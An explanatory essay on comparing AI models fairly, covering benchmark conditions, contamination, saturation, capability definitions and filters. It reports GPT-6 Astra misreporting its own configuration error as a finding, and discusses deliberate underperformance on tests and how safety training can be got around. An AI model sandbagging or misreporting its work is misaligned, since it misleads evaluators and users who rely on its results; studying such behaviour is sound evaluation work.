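# How to compare the capabilities of different AI models fairly

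## Why the same questions do not make the same test

Comparisons of AI models try to establish which model is better at some kind of work, such as writing code or answering medical questions. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. The models are now mainly large language models, which are networks that developers train to predict text, using very large collections of it, and then train further to follow instructions. A benchmark score depends partly on the model and partly on the test conditions, which are everything other than the model and the questions, including the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the software around the model and the computing budget. Some models gain more than others from a given set of conditions, so giving two models the same questions does not always give them the same test.

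Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. On a product page, Google listed this score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

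They differed a good deal. GPT-4's 86.4% was OpenAI's own published figure, from a test in which the model saw five worked examples and then answered. For Gemini Ultra, the Gemini Team (2023), in *Gemini*, sampled 32 separate chains of written reasoning per question. If enough of the chains agreed, the majority answer counted. If agreement fell below a threshold, which the team had tuned on separate validation questions, the procedure fell back on the model's single most likely answer without any written reasoning. The same technical report also contains the figures for a like-for-like comparison:

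| Conditions on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 |
| Single most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 |
| Majority of 32 reasoning chains | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 |
| 32 chains, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra |

The headline comparison used Gemini Ultra's score from the bottom row and GPT-4's from the top row. When both models were given five examples, GPT-4 led. But matching the conditions is not enough to determine which model is better, because the bottom row also tests both models under the same conditions, and Gemini Ultra leads there. The fallback added five points to Gemini Ultra's score over a plain majority vote and nothing to GPT-4's, although the team chose a separate threshold for each model. Statisticians call it an interaction when a change of conditions helps one model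 more than another, which can change their ranking.

Outside researchers soon tested the smaller Gemini Pro and three other models with common prompts. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) reports that, with five worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.5% on MMLU, the open model Mixtral 68.8%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.8% and Gemini Pro 65.2%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 70.1% and the other three scored lower. Mixtral lost nine points and fell from second place to last. Google's own table, also using five examples, had shown Gemini Pro ahead of GPT-3.5, by 71.8% to 70%. The model versions may have differed, so it's hard to know how much of the reversal comes from the prompts, but the number of worked examples clearly doesn't fully describe a test.

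### The parts of a comparison

The model is the trained network itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with the function that its network computes, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. On their account, the conditions include everything that turns this function into something a person can question.

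A query is the problem posed, and an input is the exact text that a model receives. Harding and Sharadin use the example of adding two-digit numbers. One query is the pair (23, 34), and the correct answer is 57. A tester has to turn that pair into text, which could be "What is 23 + 34?", the bare string "23 + 34 =", five solved sums followed by the new one, or the question plus a request to add the units first and then the tens. These are four inputs from one query, and a model may get some right and others wrong. The rule that turns each query into an input is the prompting strategy. It is often a template, such as "What is x + y?" with the numbers filled in, but in principle it can be any function from queries to inputs.

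Sampling settings control how software generates text from the network's scores. The software converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a "temperature" that makes the choice of the next token more predictable or more varied. It then draws a token, appends it and repeats. Other sampling settings limit the answer's length or specify strings of characters that end it early. Longer tasks also use a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), the software that lets a model act over many steps, with its tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Tuning is further training that changes the network's weights. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a tuned model is strictly speaking a new model, which matters for anyone who wants to tune models before comparing them.

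The last part is the scoring rule. A strict rule for the sum above might accept "57" and reject "fifty-seven" or "The total is 57." Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates because the scoring rule marked its code wrong after a superficial change in formatting.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, put most of these parts into one formula. The score of model m on a benchmark is

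score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

and it reads from the inside out. D is the set of queries, P turns them into inputs, I runs the model on those inputs under given sampling settings, E extracts the answers and marks them, and A combines the marks into one number. The model enters at a single point. A gap between two scores can come from any of the other four functions, if one of them happens to suit one model better.

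The line between model and conditions is less clear in practice than in the formula. Companies often offer their models only as a service, with content filters and hidden instructions that a tester can't remove or even see. Harding and Sharadin treat this line as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation of a model may as well count as part of the model.

### What a shared benchmark does well

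Benchmarks are still useful. A shared benchmark gives every model the same questions and every tester the same marking scheme, so researchers in different places can track small improvements without wondering whether the task has changed. Because they don't have to write new questions, they can also test the next model with little extra work.

Broad differences between models also tend to show up in their scores. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks, 48,662 questions in all, and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 95% of the variation in the scores. Models that did well on one task mostly did well on others. Claims that one model beats another at a particular task are less reliable, though these are usually the claims people want from a comparison.

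### Whether the test measures the capability it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the idea with a man who is said to be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence that he can judge Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Validity depends partly on whether the test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and partly on how closely it resembles the setting in which people will use that ability. Psychologists call this resemblance ecological validity.

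In the cybersecurity audit, four of the eight benchmarks each had more than 95% knowledge questions, while a fifth, AthenaBench, had more than 95% analysis questions. A model that is good at recalling facts and a model that is good at analysis could therefore each rank as the better "cybersecurity model", depending on which benchmark a buyer consulted.

Berriche and colleagues then looked at two pairs of very similar tasks, with one task in each pair from AthenaBench and the other from an older benchmark, CTI-Bench. If the tasks in a pair measure the same thing, they should rank the ten models in about the same order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed), and got 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other. Ten models allow 45 head-to-head comparisons. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that the two tasks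 agree on 29 of them and disagree on 16, which is not much more agreement than the half expected by chance.

Much of the disagreement came from the scoring rules. One task gave partial credit where its counterpart marked answers right or wrong, and the two treated alternative names for the same correct answer differently. Rescoring the answers on one scheme might well reduce the disagreement.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has sought ecological validity by building a test out of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark a model's output by the criteria they would use for a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable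 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. None of the six models in the test met the standard for employees.

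The October article lists some reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. I'd add that five categories of task at one organisation are a small sample, so the 17 points are evidence about work like Epoch's, not about office work in general. Still, someone choosing between these two models for research work would have learned almost nothing from the index.

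Indexes can also rank the same models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on a rival index. The two indexes use different scales and mixes of tests, and an overall ranking depends on how much weight the mix gives to mathematics, coding or other skills.

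### Whether the model had seen the answers

If a man being tested on vases has already seen every one of them with its label, a perfect score may show only that he remembers them. The same could be true of a language model's benchmark score, because models learn from a large part of the public internet, where many benchmarks are published.

Harding and Sharadin give an example from two-digit addition. A tester instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would count this as addition. Memorised answers are a less obvious case of the same problem. The output matches the answer key, but the process that produced it would fail on a sum the model had not memorised.

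In 2023, the Gemini Team tested how training on related material affects a model's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. In the report's main table, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, both with ten worked examples. The team then trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred more steps, a tiny amount for a model of that size, on extracts from the websites behind HellaSwag's training questions. That was enough to put it ahead, with 96.0% to GPT-4's 92.3% when each was given one worked example. The extracts corresponded to the training questions and not the test questions, so some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the material rather than memory of particular answers. Either kind of gain makes the ranking similarly misleading, because an outsider who saw only the two final scores could not tell that one model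 had had this extra training.

Developers search their training data for test questions and remove them. The Gemini Team did this but still found enough problems to withhold its results on the LAMBADA benchmark. The stronger remedy is to write new questions and keep them off the web. On HumanEval, a public benchmark of short programming problems, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 74.4% to 67.0%. On Natural2Code, a similar set that Google had kept private, the lead was only 74.9% to 73.9%. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but so could a change in testing conditions, because OpenAI had published the 67.0% figure earlier, while Google measured the 73.9% itself. Private questions also require outsiders to trust whoever holds them, and here the holder was Google, a competitor of OpenAI.

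### Whether scores still separate the models

A benchmark is saturated when several models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey from the same year by Akhtar and colleagues, which found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Near the maximum score, a half-point difference may reflect a few ambiguous questions or chance.

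*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) keeps its questions easy and makes the marking stricter, whereas the usual response is to write harder questions. Its 544 questions, which involve tasks like counting mugs in a photograph or following a simple rule, come in families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter measure is the probability that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

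The measure penalizes occasional errors heavily. If a model answers a question correctly in c of its six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. This chance is 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. A family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 runs cuts the score from 1 to 1/3.

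The strict measure widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. The margins of error also grow, roughly threefold for this pair, but the gap grows more than fourfold, so the strict measure separates the two models better. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a panel of earlier ones had failed, so the exam is a collection of known weak spots rather than a sample of easy questions in general.

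Another way to compare models is to look at how they solve the questions they all get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* simulated this with past releases. The researchers took questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved, collected correct solutions to them from models released in the next half-year, and had a language model judge the solutions in pairs. From these judgments they predicted how the newer models would do on harder questions. Their error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. The method seems promising to me but not yet dependable. In mathematics and science it did no better than that assumption in four of ten periods, and judge models from late 2024 badly underrated the first models trained to reason at length.

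### Which conditions each model should have

Even a valid, unseen and unsaturated set of questions does not determine how each model should be tested on it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) describes a recent case similar to Gemini's, on a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded 62.7% for the model with its standard scaffold and 99.9% with what it calls a provider adapter. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. Both results are real, and a rival that scored 80% would be well ahead or well behind depending on which one it was compared with.

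Some test conditions are simply mistakes. One cybersecurity benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues stopped each answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning that contains line breaks, so the software cut it off before it had answered. Letting it finish, and discarding the reasoning before marking, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When the researchers ran all eight benchmarks through one standard setup, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. They present that setup as a diagnostic tool, not as the correct one, because several of its choices have defensible alternatives. AI models can make this kind of mistake too. When one of Epoch's tasks required GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, it set their length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures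 as a finding about what those models could do.

Other conditions are matters of judgment. Kelly and colleagues ran each model at its highest setting for reasoning effort. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra lost between 18 and 20 points on the strict measure, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same. That is enough to move Gemini 4 Neon from nearly seven points behind to roughly twelve ahead. Safety filters also blocked some answers, though only from Anthropic's models. Kelly and colleagues counted these as failures, reasoning that nobody should refuse such harmless questions, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. That choice makes sense for comparing products, but not for comparing the networks behind the filters, which is what Harding and Sharadin mean by models.

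### Capabilities without a good fixed benchmark

Most capabilities that people care about have no benchmark because building one takes a lot of work. Testers then use a general benchmark instead, as they long did with MMLU. They take on all of that benchmark's problems and also have to guess that the general score reflects the capability they care about.

For some capabilities, a good benchmark may never exist. A benchmark needs queries and a standard of success that are written down in advance and that any researcher can apply. Harding and Sharadin call capabilities that don't allow this "benchmark-resistant". Some of their examples involve taste, such as writing beautiful poetry, where there is no answer key and readers can disagree without being wrong. Others involve tasks that few or no people can do, such as original scientific discovery. No one can write the answer key to an open problem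 beforehand, and once the problem is solved, it can't serve as an open one for the next model. This is true even in mathematics, where models have helped to solve long-open problems and experts or software can check a proof once it exists.

Some tests are also too dangerous to carry out. A realistic test of whether a model can persuade people with depression to harm themselves would need such people as subjects, and no decent researcher would run it. Other capabilities are too particular to one person, such as organising their calendar. Success depends on what suits that person, which may change from week to week, so a test would tell other users little about which model to choose.

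## What it means for one model to be more capable than another

A higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is more capable, but "more capable" can't simply mean "scores higher on the benchmark", because many capabilities have no benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Harding and Sharadin state theirs, which is roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this definition in explaining what evaluations aim to find out.

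The definition covers general claims, such as "Jian can hit a home run", but not claims about one occasion, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish a system's competence, its underlying knowledge or capacity, from its performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and most get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another. They know the grammar, but limited memory or attention keeps them from applying it.

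*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, borrowing from research on infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists showed them puppet shows, which require no hand control, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Working around a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

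A fair comparison sometimes needs different test materials. Firestone describes a study in which people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrank past a critical size, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and the accuracy of image-recognition networks declined only gradually, which seemed to show a deep difference. When another team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy fell sharply too.

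Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a similar case with language models. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues compared people and models on sentences like "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant word "keys". People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. In 2023 Lampinen put a few worked examples into the models' prompts to match people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

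Examples can both explain a task and teach a skill, so the re-test doesn't prove that the models had the skill beforehand. But practice could have taught the people something too, so the original gap was weak evidence of a difference in grammatical competence.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers readily suspect that a good score overstates a model's competence, but seldom suspect that a bad score understates it. A related bias is to dismiss a model's method because people would do the task differently. On their view, a model can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unfamiliar one, but not if it looks up memorised sums in a giant table.

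### Two definitions that fail

The crudest test of a capability is a single query under one set of conditions, and a model can pass it by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say it has mathematical ability. A single failure is also weak evidence, because a different prompt might have produced a success.

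The obvious fix is to say that a model can do a task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many queries. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox view and think that most machine learning practitioners hold it. It explains the common finding that a new prompt or sampling method raises a model's score without giving it a new ability.

This view still counts too much as capability. A prompting strategy could work out the answer to each query and tell the model to repeat it, and then any model that can copy text would count as able to add, translate and diagnose diseases. A model that has memorised the answers would also count as capable. One evaluation of causal reasoning found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs.

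A model can also succeed reliably by using shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that three simple rules could explain much of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the banker thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the banker". When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse.

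### Success when the model tries

Philosophers have long analysed a person's ability to do something in terms of whether they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its outputs reliably succeed across queries whenever they are best explained as directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for convenience and take no position on whether models have intentions.

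A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been slightly different. This suggests a behavioural test with two parts:

- The output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
- The output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to the task.

Here is what to expect if a model follows each of three prompts about the sum 23 + 34:

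| Prompt | Output | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Output 57 whatever I ask", then the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| "Output a random number between 50 and 60", then the question | 57, by luck | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

Changing the numbers should change the sum. Replacing (23, 34) with (24, 33) leaves it at 57, so a model that adds perfectly would look as if it were ignoring the numbers. Harding and Sharadin add that the changed inputs should resemble those the model will receive in use. A model that outputs 47 for the original question, 48 after the change of number and 47 after the change of wording is still trying to add, even though its answers are wrong.

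Their evaluation protocol has five steps:

1. Decide how to test the capability and generate many queries. For addition, these could be pairs of two-digit numbers.
2. Choose several sets of conditions, such as the plain question, five solved sums before the question, or a request to add the units first.
3. Under each set of conditions, turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
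4. Apply a test for trying, which the tester has fixed in advance, to each output. Discard the outputs that fail it.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

Step 4 removes the dictated answers and should also expose memorised ones. Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict becomes less trustworthy as more outputs are discarded. How reliably a model must succeed also depends on the task, since a single success at writing hate speech may be worrying.

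On this account, worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

### The argument for giving each model its best conditions

Harding and Sharadin use this account to reject the idea that a fair comparison must give every model identical conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

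1. Changing the conditions can change a model's performance while leaving its competence as it was.
2. The same conditions can hold some models back more than others.
3. A gap between two models under identical conditions may therefore come from the conditions and not from a difference in competence.
4. A comparison of capabilities should remove such obstacles as far as it can, by testing each model under the conditions in which it does best.
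5. Only conditions in which the model tries should count. Otherwise, a prompt that contains the answer would always be best.

In a formula, the quantity to compare would be

capability of M = max over B of P(M succeeds | M tries, B)

where B ranges over sets of conditions, and the vertical bar means "given that". The best conditions may turn out to be the same for two models, but nothing guarantees it. Some benchmark designers hold prompts fixed on purpose, and Harding and Sharadin think that this measures something else.

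There is good evidence that identical test conditions can hamper some models more than others. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They measured each skill in a more demanding and a less demanding format. For grammar, they showed a model two sentences and asked which was more correct in the more demanding format. In the less demanding one, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

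Models generally scored lower in the demanding format, and the drop was larger for smaller models. This interaction between format and model size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. The Pythia models were an exception to the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested a single model at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the less demanding formats.

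An extra demand differs from extra difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the same sums into a story adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic. A format with many such demands tends to exaggerate a large model's lead over a small one. Hu and Frank's models were small by today's standards and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

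There is still a large step from "remove the obstacles" to "use the best conditions", which is a much stronger requirement. Lampinen gave the models preparation similar to what people had received and did not search for the prompt that maximised their scores. Most of the objections below concern this step.

### When the conditions do part of the work

Changing the conditions of a test plausibly leaves a model's competence unchanged when the change only removes an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental network that can run its internal computation for more or fewer rounds before it answers. One test sentence describes someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few rounds the network favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The extra rounds added no information,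 so they seem to have revealed an answer the network could already work out.

Tools are harder to classify. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles in which one string changes and the solver has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, and that the models counted poorly when they couldn't run code.

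If such software raises a model's score, it has either removed an obstacle or supplied part of the skill, depending on what the test is meant to measure. Counting is arguably incidental to analogy, so software that counts for the model removes an obstacle in a test of analogy. In a test of arithmetic, the same software would supply part of the skill being tested. Harding and Sharadin accept that a complex enough scaffold makes a new model, but they give no rule for deciding when a scaffold is complex enough.

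A tester can at least measure how much the help contributes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, scores the same task with no help, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with wrong answers to them. If two models score differently unaided but the same when given correct preliminary answers, the gap probably comes from the preliminary steps.

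A deeper objection is that models may have no inner competence that stays the same when test conditions change. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond showing certain patterns of behaviour. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to things such as solving logic puzzles, continuing number sequences and having a good working memory. Freiesleben suggests starting with the network from human psychology, but accepts that the one for language models may turn out to be different.

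This does not undermine Harding and Sharadin's definition, which only concerns what a model would do under various conditions. Their idea that a fixed competence lies behind the scores is harder to defend. On Freiesleben's view, a lead on one reasoning test is also weak evidence of better reasoning unless results on related tests relate to each other as the theory predicts.

### No search shows that the best conditions were found

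Suppose model A's highest score over a thousand prompts is 70% and model B's highest over ten prompts is 65%. Leaving chance aside, each score is a lower bound on what the model could do with its best prompt. Model B might reach 80% with an eleventh prompt. Harding and Sharadin's protocol does not address this problem. The tester tries several sets of conditions, but the negative verdict in step 5 requires that no successful set exists, even among those not tried.

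Firestone makes the same concession about one of his strongest examples. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, the best network was still no better than chance after a million training examples, while people learned it from six. Firestone thinks this difference is probably deep, because the obvious obstacles don't explain it. He grants that another test might still reveal the ability, as a more accommodating test might have for Nim.

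Failures can still add up to strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* treats testing as a way to update the probability that a model has an ability, while explicitly allowing for other causes of failure. In an invented example, a tester starts with a 50% probability that a model has the ability. The test's format is awkward, so the model would fail 40% of the time even with the ability, and 95% of the time without it. One failure lowers the probability to about 30%. In a better format, where a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, one failure would lower it to 5%. Ten failures on similar prompts are much weaker evidence than ten independent failures, because a problem with one prompt probably affects the others.

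Some researchers define capability by average performance rather than performance under the best conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average success over a range of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. The two definitions can rank models differently. Suppose model A scores 90% with one prompt and 50% with nine others, while model B scores 75% with all ten. Model A has the higher best score, but its average is only 54%, well below model B's. The best score matters more to a company that can spend a month refining its prompt, while the average is closer to what a casual user will get.

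### Trying does not always show in behaviour

Harding and Sharadin present their two-part test as one possible way to detect trying, and they admit several limits. Some tasks have no irrelevant changes to the input. In translation, for example, almost any rewording of the source text may call for a different output. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that produce identical behaviour in all conditions, as "real" understanding of language and thorough sensitivity to word patterns might. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model in such cases.

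Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, could help determine whether something unrelated to an ability is causing a model's failure. Millière and Rathkopf consider it the most direct way to find out. However, the patterns researchers identify inside a network may contribute little to what the network does.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch. Suppose a model answers every sum with a number one too high. It outputs 58 for 23 + 34, 59 when 23 becomes 24, and 58 again when "plus" replaces the symbol. It passes both parts of the test, so an evaluator following the protocol would conclude that it tries to add and always fails. Harding and Sharadin's full definition handles this case better, because "adding and then adding one" explains the outputs better than "adding" does. But a model that deliberately made irregular mistakes only on longer sums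 would look just like one that can't do longer sums reliably.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability by how a model's success varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity by how its behaviour varies with incentives. A tester could therefore look for deliberate underperformance by keeping the questions the same and varying what the model is told about the consequences of a high score. If the model scored lower when told of some consequences than others, that would suggest a propensity. Unchanged scores would be only weak evidence against deliberate underperformance, since the model might respond to some cue that the tester didn't vary.

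### A model can be better at only part of a task

Voudouris and colleagues object to reducing a capability to a single number. They compare capabilities to fragility, which engineers measure by finding the force at which something breaks. To measure arithmetic in the same way, a tester would make the sums gradually harder and record how the success rate falls. Two models could differ in the difficulty at which their success rate drops below some threshold, or in the shape of the whole curve of success rate against difficulty.

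One model can be more accurate on easy questions and another on hard ones, so which scores higher can depend on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose model A gets 99% of two-digit sums and 30% of five-digit sums right, while model B gets 90% and 60%. On a test with equal numbers of each, model B scores 75% and model A 64.5%. If nine in ten of the sums have two digits, model A scores 92.1% and model B 87%. Neither model is simply better at addition, and choosing the best prompt for each wouldn't change that.

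Which model counts as more capable can also depend on how reliably it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success exceeds a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. Suppose that one model solves half of the tasks 95% of the time and never solves the rest, while another solves every task 60% of the time. Only the first model has any tasks within its capability if the threshold is 90%, but the second has twice as many as the first if the threshold is 50%.

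*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) deals with such variation by dividing test questions into "slices" with similar features and looking for stable patterns within each. A comparison using this method would name the slices where one model leads. This is difficult because, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know which features of a problem make it hard for a language model.

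### Refusals, filters and substitute models

A refusal fails the test for trying, because a reply like "I can't help with that" stays the same whichever details the tester changes. The protocol therefore discards refusals instead of counting them as failures, which makes sense if training has led the model to refuse tasks it can still do. Many developers train models on people's preferences between possible answers, which makes harmful answers much rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the ability to produce them in place. It changes the network little compared with the earlier training, a small amount of further tuning can undo it, and suitable prompts can get around it.

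Their account has a problem if the training works perfectly. A model that never attempts a task under any conditions has no failed attempts, so the conditional "if it tries, it succeeds" is trivially true of it. Even on a less trivial reading, it would be strange to say that the model could write hate speech when nothing could ever make it do so. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin propose also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

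Content filters work outside the network. Harding and Sharadin compare a model behind a perfect filter to a person facing a vase in thick bubble wrap. The person can still break vases, though not this one while it is wrapped. Similarly, the model keeps its general ability, but the service that combines model and filter lacks it. Philosophers say the filter "masks" the ability. Evaluators comparing networks should therefore remove the filters if the developer allows it.

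Services sometimes pass a request to a different model, so a test run through one may measure a mixture of models. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests made to Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. If the stronger model would score 80% and the weaker one 50%, and the service diverts a fifth of otherwise similar questions, the reported score will be 74%. On a sensitive topic, the service might divert nearly every question, and the score would then mostly reflect the weaker model.

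Testing whether a model is trying doesn't reveal when a weaker model has answered, because the weaker model tries too. The tester needs a record of which model produced each answer. For a customer who can only use the service as it is, though, the right thing to measure is the mixture of models.

### Masking an ability and removing it

Developers can also try to keep a model from acquiring an ability. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had left cyberattack material out of the model's training. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

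A filter could have produced a far lower score without reducing the network's hacking ability. Leaving the material out of training changed the network but removed only part of that ability, perhaps because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and the model was still much better at the test than its predecessor. The difference between filtering a model and changing what it learns matters most when anyone can download the model, because users can switch off a filter but would have to supply missing knowledge some other way.

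The lower score doesn't show how much ability is gone. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. If better instructions brought Kimi K3.1 Pro back to 90.5%, the missing ability would have been latent. If extensive prompting made no difference, the omission would more likely have removed some ability, though a better prompt might still have been missed.

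### When one model attempts fewer questions

Which model scores higher can depend on how skipped questions are counted. Suppose model A attempts 60 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 54 right, while model B attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. Model A scores higher if only attempted questions count (90% to 60%), but model B scores higher if skipped questions count as wrong (60% to 54%).

| | Model A | Model B |
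|---|---|---|
| Items attempted | 60 | 100 |
| Correct | 54 | 60 |
| Wrong | 6 | 40 |
| Success rate on attempts | 90% | 60% |
| Success rate on all items | 54% | 60% |

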